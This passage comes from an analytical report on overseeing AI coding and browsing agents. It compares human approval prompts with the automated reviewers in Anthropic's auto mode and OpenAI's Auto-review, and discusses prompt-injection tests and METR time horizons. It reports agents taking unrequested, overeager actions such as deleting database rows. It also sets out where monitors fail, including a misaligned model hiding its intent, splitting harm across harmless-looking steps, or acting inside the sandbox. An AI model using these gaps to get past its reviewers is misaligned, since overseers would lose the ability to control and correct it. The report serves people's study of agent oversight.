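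A reviewer who checks finished work can see what the agent did, but can prevent only what has not yet taken effect. The engineer can reject the new billing code before it goes live but cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make this point about payments and messages, where a confirmation afterwards "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in only six, and means of recovery in two. Companies may have controls that they don't publish.

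Finished work is also hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent that lists its steps and takes screenshots. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the person and the agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. In a later study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

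### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, alongside the change of default in Claude Code, Anthropic published the most direct measurement of what people catch at approval prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command could do no damage.

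The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The human testers caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer missed. They blocked six commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so the ones it missed may have been harder for people to catch too.

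Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session, when the testers were presumably fresh.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the approval prompt in the billing example would save about $4 an hour instead of $18. It reduces the work done by 3.3 points, worth $3.33, so the savings would only slightly exceed the value of the lost work. At a 5% catch rate, it would save $1.50, less than the lost work is worth. Even at 13.6%, it prevents only about $1.20 of harm per point of work lost, far less than the restriction on bulk email and deletion does.

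It is uncertain how far this result applies to real work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer whose customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous, while many real ones look routine. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers. Unless the vendor randomized when the swap happened, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

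Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no false-block rate for the experiment, even though a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his weblog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he noted that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims. In response, he worked on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

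Some evidence from real projects supports this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions are not typical.

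### A much higher catch rate

People can do far better than 13.6%. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, while 94.1% of the actions the task required went ahead.

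Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, while Anthropic's testers read commands. More than a third of Yan's actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect it. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session, which is closer to real use but probably still more frequent. Yan's session was also short, with fewer than fifty prompts, so participants had less chance to tire of reviewing them.

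Not all of the remaining 40% of approvals were lapses of attention either. In the group that had to approve or reject every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants probably liked the idea of the call. Overeager actions in general present this difficulty, because a reviewer may welcome something they never asked for.

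### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, according to Anthropic. The 39% is good evidence that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how much danger they catch. A plan offers more to disagree with than a permission prompt, and someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different design. In another company's system, which Felder and colleagues cite, engineers approved 82% of plans.

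Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, which gives a rough floor for judging the experiment. After 50 prompts, the testers were doing little better than this floor.

Developers' own accounts are rosier. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits:

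- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

About three quarters said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, an average catch rate understates how often people catch obviously risky actions. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands that were obviously risky.

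Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions more carefully than others do. In the survey of 203 coding-agent users by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. By type of action, the share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did, so for most of them a bad approval might leave no record that anyone would check.

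Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, but it probably doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless. All these figures are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much scrutiny can be sensible.

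In the same survey, 65% of developers said they had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This is partly because such commands are rarer than misunderstandings. But the pattern also fits the other evidence that people are reasonably good at noticing when an agent is doing the wrong job, which is mostly an ongoing problem, and poor at spotting a single command that does immediate damage.

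### When people switch the prompts off

If an agent asks for approval too often, a company can end up with no approval prompts at all. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. The easiest remedy is a standing rule that approves actions in advance, and such rules are often much broader than the people who write them may realise.

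Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any command without asking. Another 43% had a rule that let it run an interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python. The interpreter rule is nearly as permissive, because the agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything it could do from the command line, including deleting files. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 62% had at some point either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

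*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that a failure of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the command. Some reports involve both. According to the paper, users who switch prompts off accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

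In the model, a prompt's catch rate should therefore include the sessions where it never appears. Prompts are off in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, so a catch rate of 13.6% in the rest would mean about 10% overall, and broad standing rules would lower it further. A company that adds prompts for harmless commands may therefore get less protection from the prompts that matter. It could forbid employees to switch prompts off, but they would then probably do more of the clicking that Anthropic measured after the fiftieth prompt.

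### Automation bias and loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this bias gets worse with practice, because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities it requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of automation" (1983). Bainbridge observed that the better an automated system works, the less its operators practise the task themselves, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails.

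In the billing agent's case, an engineer who once knew the invoicing code well would now mostly approve changes to it. After a year, the engineer might still read every plan but would be less likely to notice one that mishandles refunds.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and draw largely on self-reports and research into other kinds of automation. Felder and colleagues cite some direct evidence on agents, from a study that followed people reviewing agents' code over time. Approvals rose and comments on individual lines became rarer. That would also happen if the code had improved or if reviewers had correctly learned which agents to trust.

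Some of the proposed remedies can work even when the reviewer's judgement has declined. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and making sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray queue.

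Planted errors would also let a company measure its catch rate, which it cannot learn from ordinary approval records. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each person one planted error, and a company could run the same test on its engineers in their own projects, as long as approving the planted command did nothing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the scores.

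### What an interruption costs

Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or roughly eight seconds each. If an engineer costs $150 an hour and an agent costs $100, eight seconds of both costs about 56 cents. If each dangerous action would cost $5,000 and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, a prompt pays for itself when at least about one in 1,200 of the actions it covers is dangerous. This suggests requiring prompts for bulk email and deletion but not for commands that only read files.

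If the engineer is away from the desk, a five-minute wait costs another $8.33 of the agent's time, and about one action in 76 then has to be dangerous for the check-in to be worth its cost. No published study seems to measure how long agents wait for people in practice. This is a serious gap because the wait could easily cost more than the review.

Anthropic reports that users with the automated reviewer on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), which gives an indirect estimate of how much manual approval slows work. If approval prompts explained the whole difference, they would be reducing output by a fifth. The true share is probably lower, because keen users are more likely to have adopted the automated reviewer. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

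Zhou and colleagues provide the best timings for longer check-ins. Their experiment compared check-ins during a task with a single one at the end. Tasks took a little over four minutes on average. People spent 13% of that time confirming that the work was correct and 9% tracing errors, and the agent's running time made up the rest. Each confirmation was 38% shorter when check-ins came during the task, because people only had to consider the latest steps. Check-ins during the task cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, made almost no difference for errors in the middle, and added 4.5% for late ones.

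Supervising agents takes effort as well as time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Those who found it more demanding to handle approval requests and other interruptions were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. The correlation is weak, and the causation could run in either direction. If interruptions do wear people down, though, each prompt also lowers the quality of the next review.

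### Would fewer, better-prepared check-ins catch more?

One reply is that people review badly because companies ask them to review too much. In Turan's hypothetical, one system sends its reviewer five actions a day and another sends five hundred, and the reviewer who gets five reads each one properly.

Anthropic's figures support this up to a point. A filter that kept a tester at the early rate of 17%, instead of the late rate of 5%, would more than triple the catch rate. The filter will miss some dangerous actions, but it would still do more good than harm if it passed at least 29% of them on to the tester (5 divided by 17), or at least 80% if the comparison is with the average rate of 13.6%. On these figures, 17% is the most that fewer prompts of the same kind could achieve, so any larger improvement has to come from better preparation.

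Yan directly tested the effect of prompting participants less often by comparing the group that approved every action with two others. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the remaining ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. In the other, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

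| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model filters, then the person decides | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules, then decides the rest | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who saw only the actions a filter flagged blocked slightly less than those who saw every action, even though the filter missed nothing. The gap is small enough to be chance. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, possibly only because the filter had removed the easy ones. The experiment is a weak test of fatigue, since 18 prompts may not tire anyone, but it suggests that showing people fewer actions won't by itself make them stricter.

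Setting rules in advance did worse than either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. It isn't clear why they were so lenient. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.

Better preparation has had mixed results. Felder and colleagues built a tool that marks the assumptions in an agent's plan and lets the reviewer comment on each part, and compared it with ordinary plan modes in a study of 16 developers. With the tool, review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes, including the agent's time to revise, compared with 8.2 minutes without it. Developers also caught more misunderstandings and omissions. Across all the sessions, they corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with the tool and seven times without it, and asked for tests or other evidence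 20 times with it and six times without it. But they scored no better on a quiz about the plan, although 15 of the 16 thought the tool had helped them understand it better.

Agents then carried out all 32 plans and did the same tasks 16 more times without a plan. Every version passed every test of the required behaviour. The tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit. The tests also did not cover everything the developers had asked for. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 specific requests made with the tool and 11 of 18 made without it.

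Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface for reviewing finished work, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. This is worrying if a company plans to let agents run unchecked for longer on the basis of better reviews.

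*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan. However, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered such actions than whether they corrected them. If that holds more widely, plan reviews help mainly by preventing some problems, which lowers λ in the model, and a company would still need something else to catch the rest.

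Some evidence also supports closer involvement. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that let them inspect and change each step as it worked, and they found errors that a review at the end would have missed. Taking part in the work is different from approving a stream of commands, and it keeps the person in practice, but it uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

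Replacing many prompts with one plan review and a few well-chosen check-ins would probably catch more misunderstandings and take less of reviewers' time. Nobody has shown that it would raise the catch rate for a single dangerous command to anything near the 60% in the billing example. Showing reviewers what a command would do, instead of the command itself, may be the most promising change. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and checks the effects before allowing it. It blocked only 1.0% of the harmless commands in one set of tests, but a program makes the decision in that system, not a person. Developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code report approving fewer risky actions without close review, but Wu and colleagues still list it as an open question whether previews improve people's decisions or only make people more confident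 in them.

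## Automated review in place of a person

An automated reviewer takes a few seconds per action and does not get tired or take breaks. In the experiments for *Shall We Approve?*, a language model reviewed each command along with the preceding conversation and took a median of 3.3 seconds to decide. At $100 an hour for the billing agent's time, that is about nine cents per review, compared with 56 cents for a person who answers at once. Suppose the reviewer stops 83% of dangerous actions, a rate Anthropic measured on a small set of real cases, and each dangerous action would have cost $5,000. Review then pays for itself if at least one in 45,000 reviewed actions is dangerous. For a person, the figure was one in 1,200.

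If every action were reviewed, an agent that takes four actions a minute would still spend 22% of its time waiting for approval. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex therefore both let most actions run without review, but they choose those actions differently.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode lets actions that cannot change anything run without review, such as reading a file or searching for a phrase. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because an engineer can undo those edits through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Users can exempt specific commands, but auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, which many users had written to avoid prompts.

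The review has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the second stage rarely runs.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also does not read the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker would plant instructions there. A separate scanner checks those and warns the agent about suspicious text. Anthropic found that adding the material the reviewer leaves out made it worse at catching overeager actions. But without that material, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made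 it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. If nobody is available, the run ends. Without such a rule, an agent could keep trying until a dangerous action got through. If the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged every attempt independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% over three attempts and 98% over 20. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower.

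Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer less safe but greatly reduces false blocks. In the billing example, the fast filter alone would block about 20 harmless actions an hour. If each block delayed the agent by a minute, the agent would lose a third of its working time. Using both stages cuts false blocks to about one an hour, which saves roughly $32 of work an hour. The harmful actions that the second stage wrongly allows add only about $3 an hour to the irreversible loss.

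The 17% is the most informative of these numbers and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

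In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not authorised it to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. A more capable model might do better, but some of these cases would be hard for anyone to judge from the user's messages alone.

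### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex uses a sandbox to decide what needs review. By default the agent can read files, edit those in its working folder and run local commands, with no network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside these limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of to the user. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says that changing the reviewer leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

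This reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. The extra context should help it judge whether an action makes sense, but also exposes it to any text an attacker has planted. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can authorise one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

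Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer alternative | 4 |
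| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

At four actions a minute, an agent would take about 42 hours to get through 10,000 actions. It would interrupt its user every three and a half minutes under manual approval, but only about once in 14 hours with Auto-review. Because of the sandbox, 93% of actions need no review, human or automated. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the task and on how the sandbox is set up.

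Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests from March 2026. Its false-block rate for these requests is at most roughly 0.9%, because some of what users approved may have been dangerous. On synthetic tests, it stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections drops to 90.2% when deletion and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. They give no sample sizes.

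OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because one company tested on invented cases and the other on real ones. Results also depend heavily on how researchers invent the cases. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them.

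### What the reviewer adds to the billing example

If the billing agent's actions divide up as they do in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer handles about 17 requests an hour, which together take just under a minute. If a denial delays the agent by a minute when it finds another way, and by five minutes when it has to wait for the engineer, the total comes to about 2.3 points of work.

Bulk emails and deletions in the live customer database reach outside the sandbox, so the reviewer checks them. If it stops 83% of the dangerous ones, it prevents about $25 an hour of irreversible loss, or roughly $10.60 per point of work. On these figures, it prevents more loss per point of work than restricting bulk email and deletion ($6.00) or halving the interval between hourly check-ins ($1.05).

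That ranking depends on what share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops. At 47%, the reviewer and the restriction are equally good, and below that the restriction is better. The break-even rate varies with how much work the restriction blocks, so a company that hardly ever needs bulk email should forbid it.

The reviewer does not reduce the $10.50 an hour that the company loses to ongoing problems. Neither company's system reviews edits made inside the project, such as a faulty change to the billing code. Reviewing them would not help much, because both systems check for dangerous actions, not for a wrong diagnosis of why customers receive two invoices, so someone still has to check the work.

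### Later results from Anthropic

Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is still the main evidence from real projects, and Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, and some seem to have chosen it according to the task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode but switches back to manual when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many people keep manual approval for sensitive work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the automated reviewer is no better than a person. But auto mode sessions probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make the reviewer look worse than it is.

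The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of sessions against 0.063% in manual sessions. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed that much, but Anthropic does not report them.

Team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but this finding is also hard to interpret because they chose the mode themselves. Nuro's engineers, for example, use it for research agents that work overnight to improve a measurable score. Such work suits auto mode and might produce a lot of finished code even without it. A better test would compare output before and after the August change for people whose default was switched without their asking.

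The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem, because the person and the reviewer judged the same commands, and the reviewer stopped 89% of them. An outside test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also gives a fairly clean result. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that worked. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

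The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on these also began at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted.

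Auto mode now blocks sending code or secrets outside the company even if the user asks for it, so a person has to run such a command or switch modes. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer also receives information about what would be lost. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions that a script starts without a person continued to start in manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

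### Prompt injection

Anthropic also commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the July 2026 versions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% without it.

This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's reviewer than it may appear, because even with all the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which cut successful attacks by about 70%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection, without either company's built-in browser protections. OpenAI has since released a new version of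 Auto-review, which might do better.

Willison (2026) doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious program inside an ordinary-looking software package. The reviewer would receive a routine request to install or run something.

### Independent tests

Automated review performs much worse on cases chosen to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instructions didn't specify exactly what the agent could change. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits inside the project, which it does not review.

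Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It was about as likely to block a harmless action as a dangerous one, so it did no better than blocking actions at random. In the billing example, a catch rate of 30% would save about $3.80 per point of work, less than the restriction saves, even before counting the extra false blocks.

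Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because most requests in ordinary use are less ambiguous. But it suggests that users can easily make the reviewer more accurate by writing specific requests. For example, the reviewer can check a deletion against "delete the test invoices from March" more easily than against "tidy up the invoices".

In October 2026, *Shall We Approve?* compared auto mode with several other systems on 682 coding tasks. Each was a legitimate request that an agent could easily carry out in a harmful way. The paper's own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed, did best:

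| System | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Review of effects, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Review of effects, in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 48.6% |

Compared with the run with no approval, auto mode prevented about five harmful outcomes per 100 tasks but lost about 13 safe completions. That is a poor trade-off, but the run with no approval used the researchers' own software, so Claude Code itself may account for some of the lost work. The test also used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so it measures auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. Comparing the two systems inside Claude Code is fairer because they used the same models. Showing the reviewer the effects reduced harm by about a third, and the agent completed slightly more work.

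In a second set of tests, giving the reviewer a report of a command's effects worked better than stricter instructions alone. The researchers hid harmful code in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each case with a harmless one with the same request and command. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous cases. A more suspicious reviewer that also saw only the conversation and the command allowed harm in 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless cases. When given a report of the effects, the same reviewer allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous cases and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones.

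Running the command on a copy first added only about half a second per approved action. However, this works only for effects that stay inside the copy. The billing company could run a cleanup script on a copy of the files to see what it deletes, but it can't test an email to ten thousand customers by sending it.

### Sequences of actions and hidden intentions

Both companies' reviewers judge one action at a time. They can see earlier actions in the session, which helps when the latest step looks suspicious in light of the others. But if every step is acceptable by itself, the reviewer may never have grounds to block one. *Shall We Approve?* acknowledges that it leaves open the problem of an agent spreading harm over several innocent-looking commands, and none of its tests included an attacker who tried this. A company would need a different kind of check-in, a review of the whole run's record,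 in addition to approval of single actions.

Anthropic does something like this when one agent hands part of its work to another. Before the results come back, the reviewer checks everything the second agent did, in case planted instructions redirected it. If the reviewer finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but does not discard them.

A misaligned model poses a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. Anthropic's reviewer ignores whatever the agent says about its own motives, so hiding a motive doesn't help the agent if the action itself breaks a rule, but the reviewer offers little protection if the action looks ordinary.

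OpenAI uses a separate system to monitor its internal agents for signs of misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in this system during a three-week test. OpenAI has since said that it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models indicate that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

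## How risk grows with time left unchecked

The billing agent takes four actions a minute, or nearly two thousand in an eight-hour night. If problems start at a constant rate, a longer run is riskier only because it contains more hours. If the rate climbs during the run, the eighth hour is more dangerous than the first, and check-ins that reset the agent are more useful, as in the cost model.

If problems start at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one within *t* hours is 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. At the billing agent's invented rate of 0.02, the chance is 2% for one hour, 15% for eight and 38% for 24. The agent has a 98% chance of getting through the next hour without a problem however long it has been running, so eight one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one eight-hour run. Extra check-ins therefore shorten problems but don't prevent them.

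### Ord's half-life

The best-known evidence for a constant rate is about failed tasks, not harm. METR measures how often agents complete software tasks of different lengths, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results on 170 tasks roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. If that rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length also squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

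On this model, higher reliability requires shorter tasks. Tasks have to be about a third as long as the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. That ratio is about a quarter instead of the predicted third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

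### Task length is not running time

METR calls the half-life the *50% time horizon*, and it has grown greatly since Ord wrote. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to a news summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

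The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the conclusion that a company can leave such an agent alone for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. An agent may also run for days solving a thousand separate one-hour problems in a row, but METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

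The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which few companies would accept for work on their own servers. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% means seven to ten hours at 80%. METR scores agents on whether they complete the task, so one that fixed the invoices but deleted a colleague's work along the way could still pass.

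Long time horizons are also poorly measured. The task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable, and its November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

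Horizons are much shorter on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons from real work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which Naam based on a separate index of model capability. Even so, a company deciding how long to let its agents run unchecked would learn more from their failures than from METR's chart.

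### Does the rate change during a task?

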